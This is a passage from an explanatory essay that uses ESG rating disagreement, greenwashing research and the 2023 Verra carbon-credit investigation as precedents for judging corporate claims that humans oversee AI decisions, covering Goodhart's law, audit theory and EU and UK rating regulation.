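# ESG ratings, greenwashing and carbon-offset scandals as precedents for corporate claims of human oversight of AI

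## What is being compared, and how a measure loses its meaning

Companies often make public claims about things that outsiders cannot see. An asset manager may tell investors that a fund is sustainable, and a bank may tell its regulator, or the people whose loans it refuses, that a human reviews every AI decision. Sustainability claims have a long history, which has produced an industry of ratings, certificates and audits, several scandals, and a body of law. Claims about human oversight of AI are newer, and far fewer such checks and laws apply to them. The history of sustainability claims may therefore suggest what will happen to claims about oversight, and what might keep them truthful.

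Outsiders can't verify either claim from what they are shown. An investor who opens the fund's list of holdings sees company names, but not whether those companies pollute less than others, or less than they would have without the fund's money. A rejected loan applicant gets a letter that would read the same whether a reviewer spent twenty minutes on the file or clicked "confirm" on four hundred files that afternoon. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) treats this gap in knowledge as the common root of greenwashing, which is presenting a product, fund or company as environmentally better than the evidence supports, and "AI washing", which is exaggerating what a firm's AI does. In both cases the company knows far more than its audience, and the audience has no easy way to catch up.

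### Who makes the claims, who pays and who relies on them

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, and an ESG rating scores a company's performance or risk in those areas. Specialist firms sell ratings mainly to investors, who use them to decide what to hold, but also to companies, which use them to assess risks and opportunities in their own operations. Banks and insurers also use ratings as a reference in their investments, so a bad rating can affect savers who have never heard of the firm that issued it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), a score counts as an ESG rating only if it rests on an established methodology and a defined ranking system, such as a set of grades. The regulation began to apply on 2 July 2026, according to the environmental law database of UNEP (2024), the UN's environment programme. Rating firms are still in transition. The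 law firm Arendt's *Regulation on ESG rating providers* lists a statement from the EU's markets regulator, dated 1 July 2026, on ratings that circulate before their providers are authorised.

The regulation's definition of a rating excludes sustainability reports, in which a company describes its own impacts and risks and pays for the work itself. Investors, regulators and campaigners read these reports. Rating firms read them too, so an error in a report can reappear in a rating that looks independent of it.

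A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that a project has supposedly avoided or removed. The project's developer, such as a company that protects a forest, calculates the saving. An auditor hired by the developer checks the calculation, and a registry issues the credits. An airline might then buy the credits and count them against its own emissions, which makes them offsets. Carbon credits were the subject of a newspaper exposé in 2023. The seller wants to sell as many tonnes as possible, the buyer wants cheap tonnes to advertise, and neither loses anything directly if those tonnes were never avoided or removed.

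Human oversight means an arrangement in which people can understand, correct or stop an AI system's outputs or actions. The company that runs the system usually makes the claim of oversight, employs the reviewers and keeps the records, so no outsider need be involved. Those who rely on the claim include the people affected by the system's decisions, regulators and business customers. The law makes the claim more valuable to the company. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act includes a requirement for effective human oversight, that the UK's data protection regulator wants human input to be "meaningful", and that some protections in EU data protection law cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company that can point to a human somewhere in the process may therefore owe people less than one that cannot, which gives companies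 a reason to point to one. The paper calls doing this loosely "humanwashing".

### From fact to consequence in six links

Each of these claims comes in the middle of a chain. Somebody measures an underlying fact, the company turns the measurement into a public claim, a checker examines the claim, and a user acts on it. If the claim is false, the company may or may not face a consequence.

| Link | Carbon credit | Human review of AI decisions |
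|---|---|---|
| Underlying fact | Carbon dioxide that stayed out of the air because of the project | Wrong AI decisions that a person noticed and corrected |
| Measurement | Surveys of the forest, compared with a baseline | Logs of reviews, time per case and overrides |
| Public claim | "One tonne avoided" | "A human reviews every AI decision" |
| Checker | An auditor whom the developer hires | Internal audit, an outside auditor, a regulator, or nobody |
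| User | The buyer and the buyer's customers | People subject to the decisions, business customers, regulators |
| Consequence if false | Cancelled credits, lost sales, a lawsuit | A fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract |

There may be no definite fact to measure. "Sustainable" has no single agreed meaning. A forest credit depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the project. Nobody can observe that, so the baseline in the table is an estimate. Human review also depends on a counterfactual if the reviewer is there to prevent harm, because the reviewer's contribution is the difference between what happened and what the AI system would have done alone.

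The company being measured often supplies the data, and it tends to count what is easy to count. A log can show that a reviewer opened a case and pressed a button, but not whether the reviewer understood the case. The marketing department then drops qualifications when it turns the measurement into a claim. "Staff looked at every output that the system marked as uncertain" becomes "a human reviews every AI decision", even though no one saw thousands of the other outputs.

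The checker may depend on the company for fees, see only the documents that the company selects, or lack the skill to judge them. Users are a less obvious weak point, because some of them would rather not know whether a claim is false. Examples are the airline that buys credits and a hospital that buys an AI tool partly because the words "human oversight" in the contract help it satisfy its own regulator. The consequence can be too small, come too late, or fall on the wrong person, such as the junior reviewer whose name is in the log.

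A strong link does not make up for a missing one. Very large fines achieve little if no one can show that a claim is false, and an excellent audit achieves little if nobody reads it and a bad result has no consequences.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Even a chain that works well at the start can decay, because people respond to being measured. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. His original claim, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is broader: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces that sentence to the anthropologist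 Marilyn Strathern, who used it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the American psychologist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently. Campbell argued that the more heavily a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it was supposed to track. An experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, had both effects around 1970. Schools there paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring learning and the lessons got worse. The contractors correctly said in their defence that the agreed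 goal had been to raise scores on that test.

Some of this needs no bad behaviour at all, and Manheim argues that certain forms of the problem are unavoidable. One of them is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a company's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that an investor picks the companies with the highest scores. The investor will pick good companies, but also lucky ones. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, the expected quality of a company with score *S* is

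*average + r × (S − average)*,

where *r* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. With *r* at one half, a company that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points better. Everyone in this example is honest, and the buyers are still disappointed. Now let the companies choose how they are measured, and the errors will no longer be random.

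According to a University of Bonn (2023) release on "proxy failure", researchers think a fundamental principle is at work, in which using a proxy for a goal creates pressure for the two to diverge. Campbell thought, however, that a few official statistics, including the US cost-of-living index, had stayed fairly sound despite heavy use. The law is best read as a tendency that some arrangements resist better than others.

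### Decoupling and the audit society

Goodhart's law describes a measure that was once informative, but a policy can be hollow from the day a company adopts it. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained this by arguing that organisations take on formal structures partly because society expects them to. The structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. But the expected structure often gets in the way of the work, so organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The formal policy stays in place while daily practice differs from it, and managers avoid inspecting too closely because that would put the gap on record.

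Decoupling is not necessarily cynical. Staff in a decoupled organisation may be conscientious people who solve problems informally because the official procedure doesn't fit the case in front of them. Meyer and Rowan also argued that decoupling flourishes where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car and show that it is defective. Showing that a school has failed to educate someone is much harder, so schools come to depend on certificates and correct procedure. In this respect, a sustainable fund and a human review process are both more like a school than a car.

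*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gives reasons to doubt that sending in an auditor is a sufficient remedy. Power was writing after some fifteen years in which audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Auditors can't usually watch the surgery or sit through the lessons, so they inspect records. The organisation therefore has to turn its work into something that leaves records, and the audit becomes a test of whether procedures and signatures are in order. Effort then moves towards the paperwork. An official summary of Power's research in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, gives the example of value-for-money audits, which promised to examine whether public policies achieved their aims but in practice tended to examine cost and countable outputs.

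Similarly, an auditor checking whether humans oversee an AI lending system could find a written policy, a training register, and a log with a name beside every decision, all in order, even if the bank's reviewers had never caught a mistake.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) reviews the limits that critics found in Power's earlier book. The book was mostly about Britain. It tended to "sample on the dependent variable", meaning it looked at places where the problem had appeared, so it could not show how often audits avoid it. It also lacked a theory of the mechanism that keeps the pattern going, which Power tried to supply in 2021 with a model of how audit trails form. The book establishes that audits can shrink into checks on paperwork, but a different kind of evidence is needed to show how often they do and which designs prevent it.

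### Four ways for a claim to mislead

Only some misleading corporate claims are lies, and a remedy for one kind of misleading claim can be useless against another.

A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false, such as a claim of human review from a company that employs no reviewers. Elsayed's catalogue of AI washing includes the opposite case, in which a company advertises a service as fully autonomous while people secretly do part of the work. Companies apparently see an advantage in hiding human involvement from some audiences and advertising it to others. Detecting lies requires investigators who can demand internal records, and deterring them requires penalties larger than the profit from lying.

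Selective truth is harder to challenge because every sentence is accurate. One of Elsayed's environmental examples is a company that leaves out its suppliers' emissions. A bank could similarly describe its careful human review of mortgage decisions without mentioning the system that automatically freezes customers' accounts. A ban on false statements doesn't prevent this, but a fixed list of things to report helps if someone other than the company draws it up.

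A claim can be too vague to check. Elsayed mentions the use of "green" and "natural" without criteria, and "appropriate human oversight" is similarly vague. No observation could contradict such a phrase, so an auditor cannot test it and a court will struggle to call it false. The remedy is to define the term with a threshold, or to prohibit its use without such a definition.

Elsayed's catalogue covers deception, so it leaves out honest measurement error, which probably accounts for some of the gap between claims and facts. A company can follow an accepted method, believe the result, and still be wrong. Better methods, independent repeat measurements and published margins of error all help. Punishing these errors could easily backfire, because companies that measure and publish would risk a penalty that companies with no measurements avoid.

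Companies can also move between these categories. If the law punishes false statements more heavily and changes nothing else, a sensible legal department will replace precise sentences with vague ones. A company that tried five accepted methods and published the most flattering result can present it as an honest error, and outsiders will have trouble telling the difference until someone repeats the measurement.

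### When does disclosure keep its substance?

A disclosure keeps its substance if the claim still varies with the fact after money or legal duties have come to depend on the claim. Suppose one bank's reviewers catch most of its AI system's mistakes and another bank's reviewers catch almost none. If both banks can publish the same sentence about human oversight at the same cost and risk, a reader can't use that sentence to tell which bank is which.

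Whether disclosure is accurate and whether it changes conduct are separate questions. A company could publish accurate figures for years and carry on as before, while another could improve because it was embarrassed by a rough figure. Evidence that reports became more accurate is therefore not evidence that companies behaved better, or vice versa.

Campbell was pessimistic, but he thought the conditions could be found, and he suggested studying cases in which someone had exposed a corrupted number. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the test. In a later, similar experiment in Seattle, the teachers' union acted as the watchdog. Presumably neither the evaluator nor the union stood to gain from high scores.

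## Why ESG raters disagree about the same company

Investors pay ESG raters to check companies' sustainability claims and score what they find. Raters working independently often fail to put companies in even roughly the same order, as they would if their scores tracked the same underlying facts. Researchers who obtained the raters' data have identified the sources of much of this disagreement.

### How a rating is built

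A rater starts by choosing the categories that count as environmental, social or governance performance, such as water, product safety or lobbying. It then picks one or more indicators for each category. For water, one indicator might be the amount that a company uses per dollar of sales, and another might be whether the company has a programme to use less. The rater gathers data on each indicator from company reports, questionnaires and public records, converts the data into scores, and combines those into a score for the category. Finally it gives each category a weight and adds up:

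*rating = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + …*

Raters make judgements at every step, including some that users rarely see. Many grade a company against others in its industry, so the grade depends on which companies they choose for the comparison. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, attribute 30% of industry-level differences in scores to how raters classify industries and form peer groups. Raters must also decide how to handle missing data. In MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*, MIT researcher Florian Berg explains that if a company doesn't publish how many women it has in management, raters will substitute another figure, which may not match what the company does.

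### How far apart six raters are

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) is the most detailed study of the disagreement. It uses ratings and their underlying indicators from six raters that all rated the same 924 companies in 2014: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The correlation between two raters' scores would be 1 if they agreed perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated. Across pairs of raters, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

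For credit ratings the equivalent figure is 0.99. Berg and his co-authors calculated it for illustration, by converting letter grades to whole numbers in data from a 1998 study. The comparison is a little unfair to ESG raters. A credit rating estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and investors can later see whether the borrower did and which rater was right. No comparable event shows whether a company was sustainable. Companies also report their finances under standards that have had a century to converge.

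Even so, a correlation of 0.54 is low for ratings that people use to choose investments. A company could be in Sustainalytics' top tenth and below average for another rater. Agreement was lowest on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.42 for social matters and 0.53 for the environment. This is odd because governance includes publicly available facts about boards.

The average correlation also gives a rough value for *r* in the earlier formula, which treats a score as part quality and part error. If two ratings consisted of the same true quality plus independent errors of equal size, the correlation between them would equal *r*. A company that scored 20 points above average would then be about 11 points above average in true quality. The true gap could be smaller, because raters who read the same misleading sustainability report may make the same mistake, and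 shared mistakes raise the correlation.

### Measurement, scope and weight

Two raters can differ because they cover different categories (scope), score the same category differently (measurement), or give categories different importance (weight). Suppose raters A and B assess one company as follows.

| Category | Rater A: score (weight) | Rater B: score (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80 (0.5) | 50 (0.5) |
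| Labour | 40 (0.5) | 40 (0.25) |
| Lobbying | Not covered | 20 (0.25) |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** |

Rater A scores the company 20 points higher overall than rater B. Both give emissions half the weight, but A's emissions score is 30 points higher, so the difference in measurement adds 15 points to the gap. Both score the company 40 for labour, but that score contributes 20 points to A's total and only 10 to B's, so the difference in weight adds another 10. Only B covers lobbying, which adds 5 points to B's total and narrows the gap from 25 points to 20.

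The minus sign on the scope figure looks strange, since 20 is a poor score for lobbying. B made room for lobbying by taking a quarter of the total weight away from labour, where the company had scored 40. Together, the two changes lowered B's total by 5, which the calculation splits into +10 for weight and −5 for scope. In their study, Berg and colleagues measured every score relative to the average, so a below-average lobbying score would lower B's total directly.

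In the real data, the six raters used 709 indicators between them, from 38 at Moody's ESG to 282 at Refinitiv, and organised them in incompatible ways. The researchers sorted the indicators into 64 categories by what each was meant to capture. They created a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator for the same thing, and left indicators with no counterpart on their own. They then estimated the weights each rater implicitly used, and the resulting formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the actual ratings. This let them break down the difference between any two raters much as in the example, using a common set of weights to isolate the effect of measurement.

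On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The split varied between pairs of raters. MSCI owned KLD, and the two ratings probably drew on similar data, so 81% of their divergence came from scope and only 17% from measurement. Moody's ESG and Refinitiv were similar in scope, and measurement accounted for 79% of their divergence.

The raters had quite different priorities. KLD gave most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's ESG gave most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Surprisingly, these differences in weighting explain only a small share of the disagreement, so a regulator who forced every rater to use the same weights would remove very little of it.

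Raters often disagreed more about individual categories than about total scores. For water, the average correlation between raters was 0.36. They disagreed even on plain facts. The correlation was 0.92 for whether a company belongs to the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for businesses, but only 0.59 for whether its chair and chief executive are different people. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

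The 56% attributed to measurement depends on how indicators are sorted into categories, which takes judgement. A broad category such as "supply chain" mixes 21 indicators from Sustainalytics with three from S&P Global. Measurement's share rose to 60% when the researchers used categories from an independent standard-setter, and data from 2017 gave similar results. But with a different statistical method, scope was as important as measurement. The evidence that weights hardly matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that measurement explains over half of the gap.

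Anyone who scored companies on human oversight of AI would face the same difficulty. One assessor might measure how many hours of training reviewers receive, while another might measure how often reviewers overrule the system. The two could rank the same companies in opposite orders even if they agreed on the purpose of oversight.

### The rater effect

Some of the measurement disagreement follows a pattern in which a company that does well with one rater on one topic tends to do well with the same rater on other topics. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, and psychologists call it the halo effect.

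To test whether a rater's general view of a company affects the scores it gives that company in individual categories, the researchers pooled the scores in the categories that the raters had in common and measured how much of the variation they could explain. Knowing only which company a score belonged to explained 22%. Adding a term for each pairing of a company with a rater, which captures whether that rater was generally kind or harsh to that company, raised this to 38%. When the researchers also allowed for companies being better in some categories than in others, the figures were 47% without the pairings and 62% with them. The rater's general view of the company added 15 or 16 percentage points. The real effect may be somewhat smaller, because adding thousands of terms to a regression improves its fit a little even if the terms mean nothing.

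A second test was run on each rater separately. If a rater's category scores all rise and fall together, a few of them should be enough to predict the overall rating. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the rating. The pattern was weakest at KLD and MSCI.

Nobody has established what causes this halo effect. Analysts at rating firms may specialise in companies instead of topics, in which case a good general impression of a company could influence every score. S&P Global suggested to the researchers that some raters won't give a good score on any question that a company leaves blank in a questionnaire. A company that rarely answers questionnaires would then score badly on every topic. Neither explanation involves dishonesty, but in both cases the errors aren't random, so investors can't rely on averaging several ratings to cancel them out. The halo effect may also help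 explain why weights matter so little, since changing them makes little difference when a rater gives a company similar scores on every topic.

### More disclosure can widen the gap

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that greater ESG disclosure leads to more disagreement among raters, not less. The same pattern could appear without disclosure causing it if controversial companies choose to disclose more. But an abstract listed under Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) reports that the result also held in a comparison of companies before and after disclosure became mandatory, which happened at different times for different companies. Mandates leave companies much less choice about disclosing, so this explanation is less likely to account for the result.

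A plausible reason is that non-disclosure is easy to score. Raters who penalise it will all give a low mark to a company that publishes nothing about water, but each has to decide for itself what forty pages on the subject mean.

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that divergence was especially large for private companies and those with complex ownership, where limited disclosure led raters to rely on industry benchmarks. The two results are compatible if the form of disclosure matters more than the amount. Replacing a guess with a standard figure should reduce disagreement, while a long narrative gives raters more to interpret. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon accordingly recommended harmonising disclosure, not just increasing it. For human oversight of AI, this would favour a few figures that every company calculates the same way over a longer description of the review process.

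### Scores that changed afterwards

A rater can also change its own past scores. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compares Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017 as downloaded in September 2018 and again in September 2020. Between the two downloads, Refinitiv announced a new method and applied it to past years as well. For the same companies and years, the median score was 18% lower in the second download, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the top tenth in the old data were still in the top tenth in the new data.

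The changes also made the ratings look more useful to investors. Companies with higher environmental and social scores did not go on to have higher share returns in the original data, but they did in the rewritten data. There, a score one standard deviation higher went with an extra 0.94 percentage points of return per year, which no investor could have earned by following the scores available at the time. The researchers suggest that raters have an incentive to make such changes, because investors choose between raters partly by how well their scores predict returns.

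The rewriting continued after the announced change. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although Refinitiv had altered raw data for only 6% of companies. The researchers consider this consistent with the incentive explanation, because outsiders find changes in how a rater combines data harder to check than changes in the data. Some of it could be innocent arithmetic, however. Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks, so a correction to one company's figures can move the scores of its competitors. The 2020 change of method also had an ordinary explanation, since Refinitiv had begun to give companies zero instead of half marks for certain items that they did not report. A Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the study's allegations, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*

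The motive is an inference, but the changes to the scores are documented. The researchers could detect them only because they had kept old copies. In January 2021, possibly in response to an earlier version of the paper, Refinitiv began selling access to the scores as they stood on each date.

### Commercial ties

Investors usually pay for ESG ratings, whereas borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. This should protect ESG raters from the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the companies they assess, as auditors often are. But in 2019 Moody's bought a majority of the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought RobecoSAM's ESG ratings business. Many of the companies the two raters scored were now paying customers of the raters' new owners.

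*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) uses these purchases as a natural experiment, with more than 25,000 ratings from before and after. The credit-rating clients' ESG scores rose afterward by 17.16% of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a company from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The increase was larger for companies that did more credit-rating business with the parent, and smaller for those with more transparent ESG disclosures, perhaps because outsiders would notice inflated scores more easily.

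Clients' scores became worse at predicting later ESG news, which supports the explanation that the parent firm raised them to favor its clients. If it had raised them because its credit analysts know things about a company that outsiders don't, the scores should have become better at predicting that news. The clients also issued more green bonds, at lower cost.

Ownership can have a similar effect. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* reports that companies sharing a major shareholder with a rater tend to receive higher scores from it. When a change in the rater's ownership created such a link, only that rater upgraded the company. Part of the difference came from positive but immaterial information that reached the rater through the common owner.

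### Who counts as a greenwasher

Researchers often use ratings to identify greenwashing, so the raters' disagreements carry over into their results. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, studied 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities. For each company they calculated a gap between talk and conduct:

*gap = standardised disclosure score − standardised emissions performance*

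A positive gap suggests greenwashing. For the disclosure score, they first used grades from CDP, which runs a climate questionnaire for companies, and then the environmental score from LSEG, which now includes Refinitiv. They kept everything else the same.

With CDP's grades, membership of a leading share index such as the FTSE 100 was the strongest predictor of greenwashing and widened the gap by 0.78 units. With LSEG's scores, the effect was 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The choice of rater could therefore determine whether a study gave investors reason to be wary of index members. Greater use of renewable energy, however, was associated with a smaller gap on both measures.

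The two versions of the gap had a correlation of 0.54. If both followed bell curves, about a third of the companies would count as greenwashers on one measure but not the other. The disclosure scores probably agree even less, because both versions subtract the same emissions figure. However, the two scores are meant to measure slightly different things. CDP grades a company's answers to a climate questionnaire, while LSEG assesses its environmental record more broadly.

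### Is the disagreement useful?

Because of that difference, the raters can reasonably be defended as answering different questions for different customers. An investor who cares about animal welfare and another who worries about environmental fines should not want the same score. This may explain some famous disagreements. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sees a sign of bias in the 2023 ratings of the Indian conglomerate Adani, when Sustainalytics saw risk in its governance while MSCI kept an A rating on one of its companies, Adani Green Energy. But Sustainalytics was judging governance and MSCI was giving a single company an overall rating, so both could have been defensible.

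Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon accept this defence for the 44% of the divergence that comes from scope and weight, but not for the 56% that comes from measurement. Two investors may disagree about how much labour practices matter, but both need to know what those practices are.

In their study, "measurement" includes the choice between staff turnover and labour lawsuits as an indicator of labour practices, and an investor could have good reasons to prefer one. The defence may therefore apply to more than 44% of the disagreement. It can't apply to a disagreement over whether a company's chair is also its chief executive, and it doesn't explain why one rater's scores for unrelated topics move together.

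An investor who buys one rating and looks only at the total doesn't see the disagreement among raters, and so can't learn from it. Investors with more money and patience can buy the underlying indicators from several raters and apply their own scope and weights, but they will still have to decide whose measurements to believe.

### What the EU and UK rules require

EU Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, requires raters to obtain authorisation and puts them under direct supervision by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, medium and large raters already in business had to give notice by 2 August and apply by 2 November, and those that gave notice may keep operating until ESMA decides on their applications. Small raters can use a lighter regime for three years.

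The EU published the detailed rules after the start date. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) describes two, both published on 28 July. One specifies what raters must disclose to the public, to users and to the companies they rate. The other sets out how raters must separate ratings from their other business. Li, Lou and Zhang documented the problem this second rule addresses, and the proposal for the EU regulation cited their findings.

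The UK is further behind. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its final rules on 3 November 2026. Raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027, and the regime takes effect on 29 June 2028 (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*). The FCA set out the fees later in November (BusinessGreen, 2026, *FCA sets out regulatory fees for ESG ratings providers*). The rules aim to improve transparency, reliability and comparability, according to Asset Servicing Times' *New FCA rules bring ESG rating providers into UK regulation*.

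The EU rules do little to regulate how raters measure companies. The Austrian regulator's page, FMA's *ESG Ratings*, lists methodology among the subjects that the regulation covers, and ESMA has published answers about rated companies' access to data so that they can look for factual errors, which could catch a wrong emissions figure. But the law firm Linklaters lists five sets of detailed rules, on safeguards, disclosure, fees, fines and applications, and none of them concerns which indicators a rater should use. One rater can count staff turnover and another can count lawsuits, and both can comply if they explain their methods.

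Rules on conflicts of interest address a real bias, but it is small compared with the general disagreement between raters. With an average correlation of 0.54, the difference between two raters' standardised scores for the same company has a standard deviation of about 0.96. The bias towards credit-rating clients was about 0.17 on a similar scale. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon suggested that regulators could also require every rater to map its indicators to a common list of categories. Raters could still choose their own methods, and investors could compare their figures for water or corruption side by side.

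## How carbon credits came to claim more than they delivered

A carbon credit is a more definite claim than an ESG rating, because it represents one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided or removed, and the counting rules are public. Yet researchers who measured what projects had achieved usually found that most of the claimed reductions had not happened. The main reason is that the baseline, the estimate of what emissions would have been without the project, was too high.

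### How a forest earns credits

Much of the research concerns REDD+ projects, whose name is short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. A developer protects a forest, for example by monitoring it better or by helping local people to farm without clearing more land, and calculates the credits as

*credits = baseline emissions − observed emissions − leakage − reserve*.

Baseline emissions are what the developer predicts the forest would have released without the project. Observed emissions come from the trees that people cut down anyway. Leakage is the emissions that the project moves somewhere else, as when a farmer who can no longer clear one valley clears the next. Permanence is the problem of keeping the carbon in the trees. A wildfire can undo in a week what a project saved over ten years, so the developer holds back some credits as a reserve to cover that risk.

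The formula works only if the baseline prevents projects from earning credits for reductions that would have happened anyway. This requirement is called additionality. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) defines a climate project as additional if it would not have happened without the revenue from selling credits. If an airline pays a landowner to preserve a forest that the landowner never meant to cut down, the payment saves no carbon and should earn no credits, even though anyone can visit the forest and count the trees.

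Verra, a non-profit organisation in Washington, runs the standard that certified nearly all the forest projects discussed here. As Verra describes it, the developer studies deforestation in a "reference region" around the project and uses it to calculate a baseline, which an auditor approves. Later the developer measures how much forest people cleared inside the project, an auditor checks the result, and Verra issues credits for the difference. Verra stresses that it issues credits only after the reduction has happened. By then the developer has measured the actual emissions, but the baseline is still a forecast. For years projects could keep the same baseline for a decade. By January 2023, Verra had shortened the period to six years, except in Peru.

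A small error in the forecast can matter a great deal. A simplified example, which ignores leakage and the reserve, is a forest of 100,000 hectares that holds the equivalent of 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare.

| | Forest lost per year | Emissions per year (tonnes) | Reduction per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, with the project | 0.3% (300 hectares) | 120,000 | |
| Developer's baseline | 2% (2,000 hectares) | 800,000 | 680,000 |
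| True counterfactual | 0.5% (500 hectares) | 200,000 | 80,000 |

The project receives 680,000 credits a year for saving 80,000 tonnes, an over-crediting ratio of 8.5. It cut deforestation by 40%, which would be a good result for many conservation projects, so it isn't a sham. The developer could earn another 120,000 credits a year by stopping the remaining deforestation completely, which might take years of work with local people. Raising the baseline from 2% to 2.3% would earn the same number of credits and only requires changing an assumption in a spreadsheet. Thales West, a former project auditor who became one of the main researchers in this field, told Eos that the more "catastrophic" the baseline is, the more credits a project can claim.

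A bank could inflate a claim about human oversight of AI by the same subtraction. Suppose 300 wrong loan decisions a year get past its reviewers. If the bank assumes that its AI system alone would have made 2,000, it can claim that the reviewers prevented 1,700. If the system would really have made only 500, they prevented 200, and the claim is again 8.5 times the true figure. Unlike the forest developer, the bank can record what the AI system decided before a reviewer saw the case. Someone still has to work out which of those decisions were wrong, but the bank has to guess less of the baseline.

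### The investigation of January 2023

On 18 January 2023 the Guardian, the German weekly Die Zeit and the non-profit newsroom SourceMaterial published a nine-month investigation into Verra's forest credits. Verra approved three out of every four carbon credits in the world at the time, according to SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con* (2023). The reporters compared scientists' estimates of how much deforestation 29 projects had prevented with the number of credits in Verra's database. They calculated that only 5.5 million of 95 million credits represented real reductions. The other 94% were probably worthless, and only eight of the projects had reduced emissions at all. The buyers included Disney, Netflix, United Airlines and Chevron.

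The reporters also found that Kyle Holland, an auditor who reviewed Verra's VM0015 method before its adoption, had warned that it would "grossly overestimate deforestation" and suggested a correction. The final version let each project choose between Holland's correction and the original, even though developers are paid by the tonne and so have little reason to choose the stricter option.

The Swiss company South Pole first estimated that its Kariba project in Zimbabwe would prevent 52 million tonnes of emissions, then raised the estimate to 197 million. South Pole said it had originally adapted Verra's model to make it more conservative, and that Verra had objected and ordered it to redo the calculation. If that is right, the estimate rose because South Pole followed Verra's rules more closely. Verra declined to comment on whether it had ordered the recalculation.

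Developers can also manipulate the observed emissions, though this is easier to catch. Elias Ayrey, a former chief scientist at the credit seller Pachama, noticed that a project in the Peruvian Amazon seemed to be redrawing its boundaries to exclude places where farmers had felled trees. Verra warned the developer that this was unacceptable, according to an auditor's report. A few days later, the developer and the auditor agreed to take no further action, and the number of credits stayed the same. Verra told SourceMaterial that its warning was based on a "miscommunication".

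Verra collected 10 cents for each credit it verified, so it had no more to gain from a lower number of credits than the sellers and buyers did. Ayrey nevertheless thought that fraud and corruption explained little of the problem, and that most people at Verra meant well but didn't realise how flawed the detailed rules were.

Verra replied on the day of publication that the claim of consistent over-issuing was wrong, because the underlying studies ignored the local causes of deforestation. In a longer technical review, Verra later called two of the three studies "patently unreliable". Some of its criticisms of the journalism were fair. The reporters had not published their own calculations, so outsiders could not check them. They had also used the third study, by Cambridge researchers, for a separate analysis that compared measured results with developers' advance predictions, although Verra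 issues credits based on later figures, which are often smaller.

Verra also pointed out that the studies disagreed. Of the 12 Brazilian projects that both teams examined, West's team found that 4 had reduced deforestation, while the Cambridge team found that 11 had. Overall, the Cambridge team found that projects had cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years. Verra took this as evidence that its projects worked, and many probably did. But a project can work well and still sell credits that mostly represent no real saving. In the imaginary forest above, the project cut deforestation by 40% but received credits for 8.5 times the real saving.

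Verra's chief executive stood down soon after the story appeared, according to The Conversation's *‘Worthless’ forest carbon offsets risk exacerbating climate change* (2023). The voluntary carbon market lost more than $1.1 billion in value that year.

### Comparing a forest with its double

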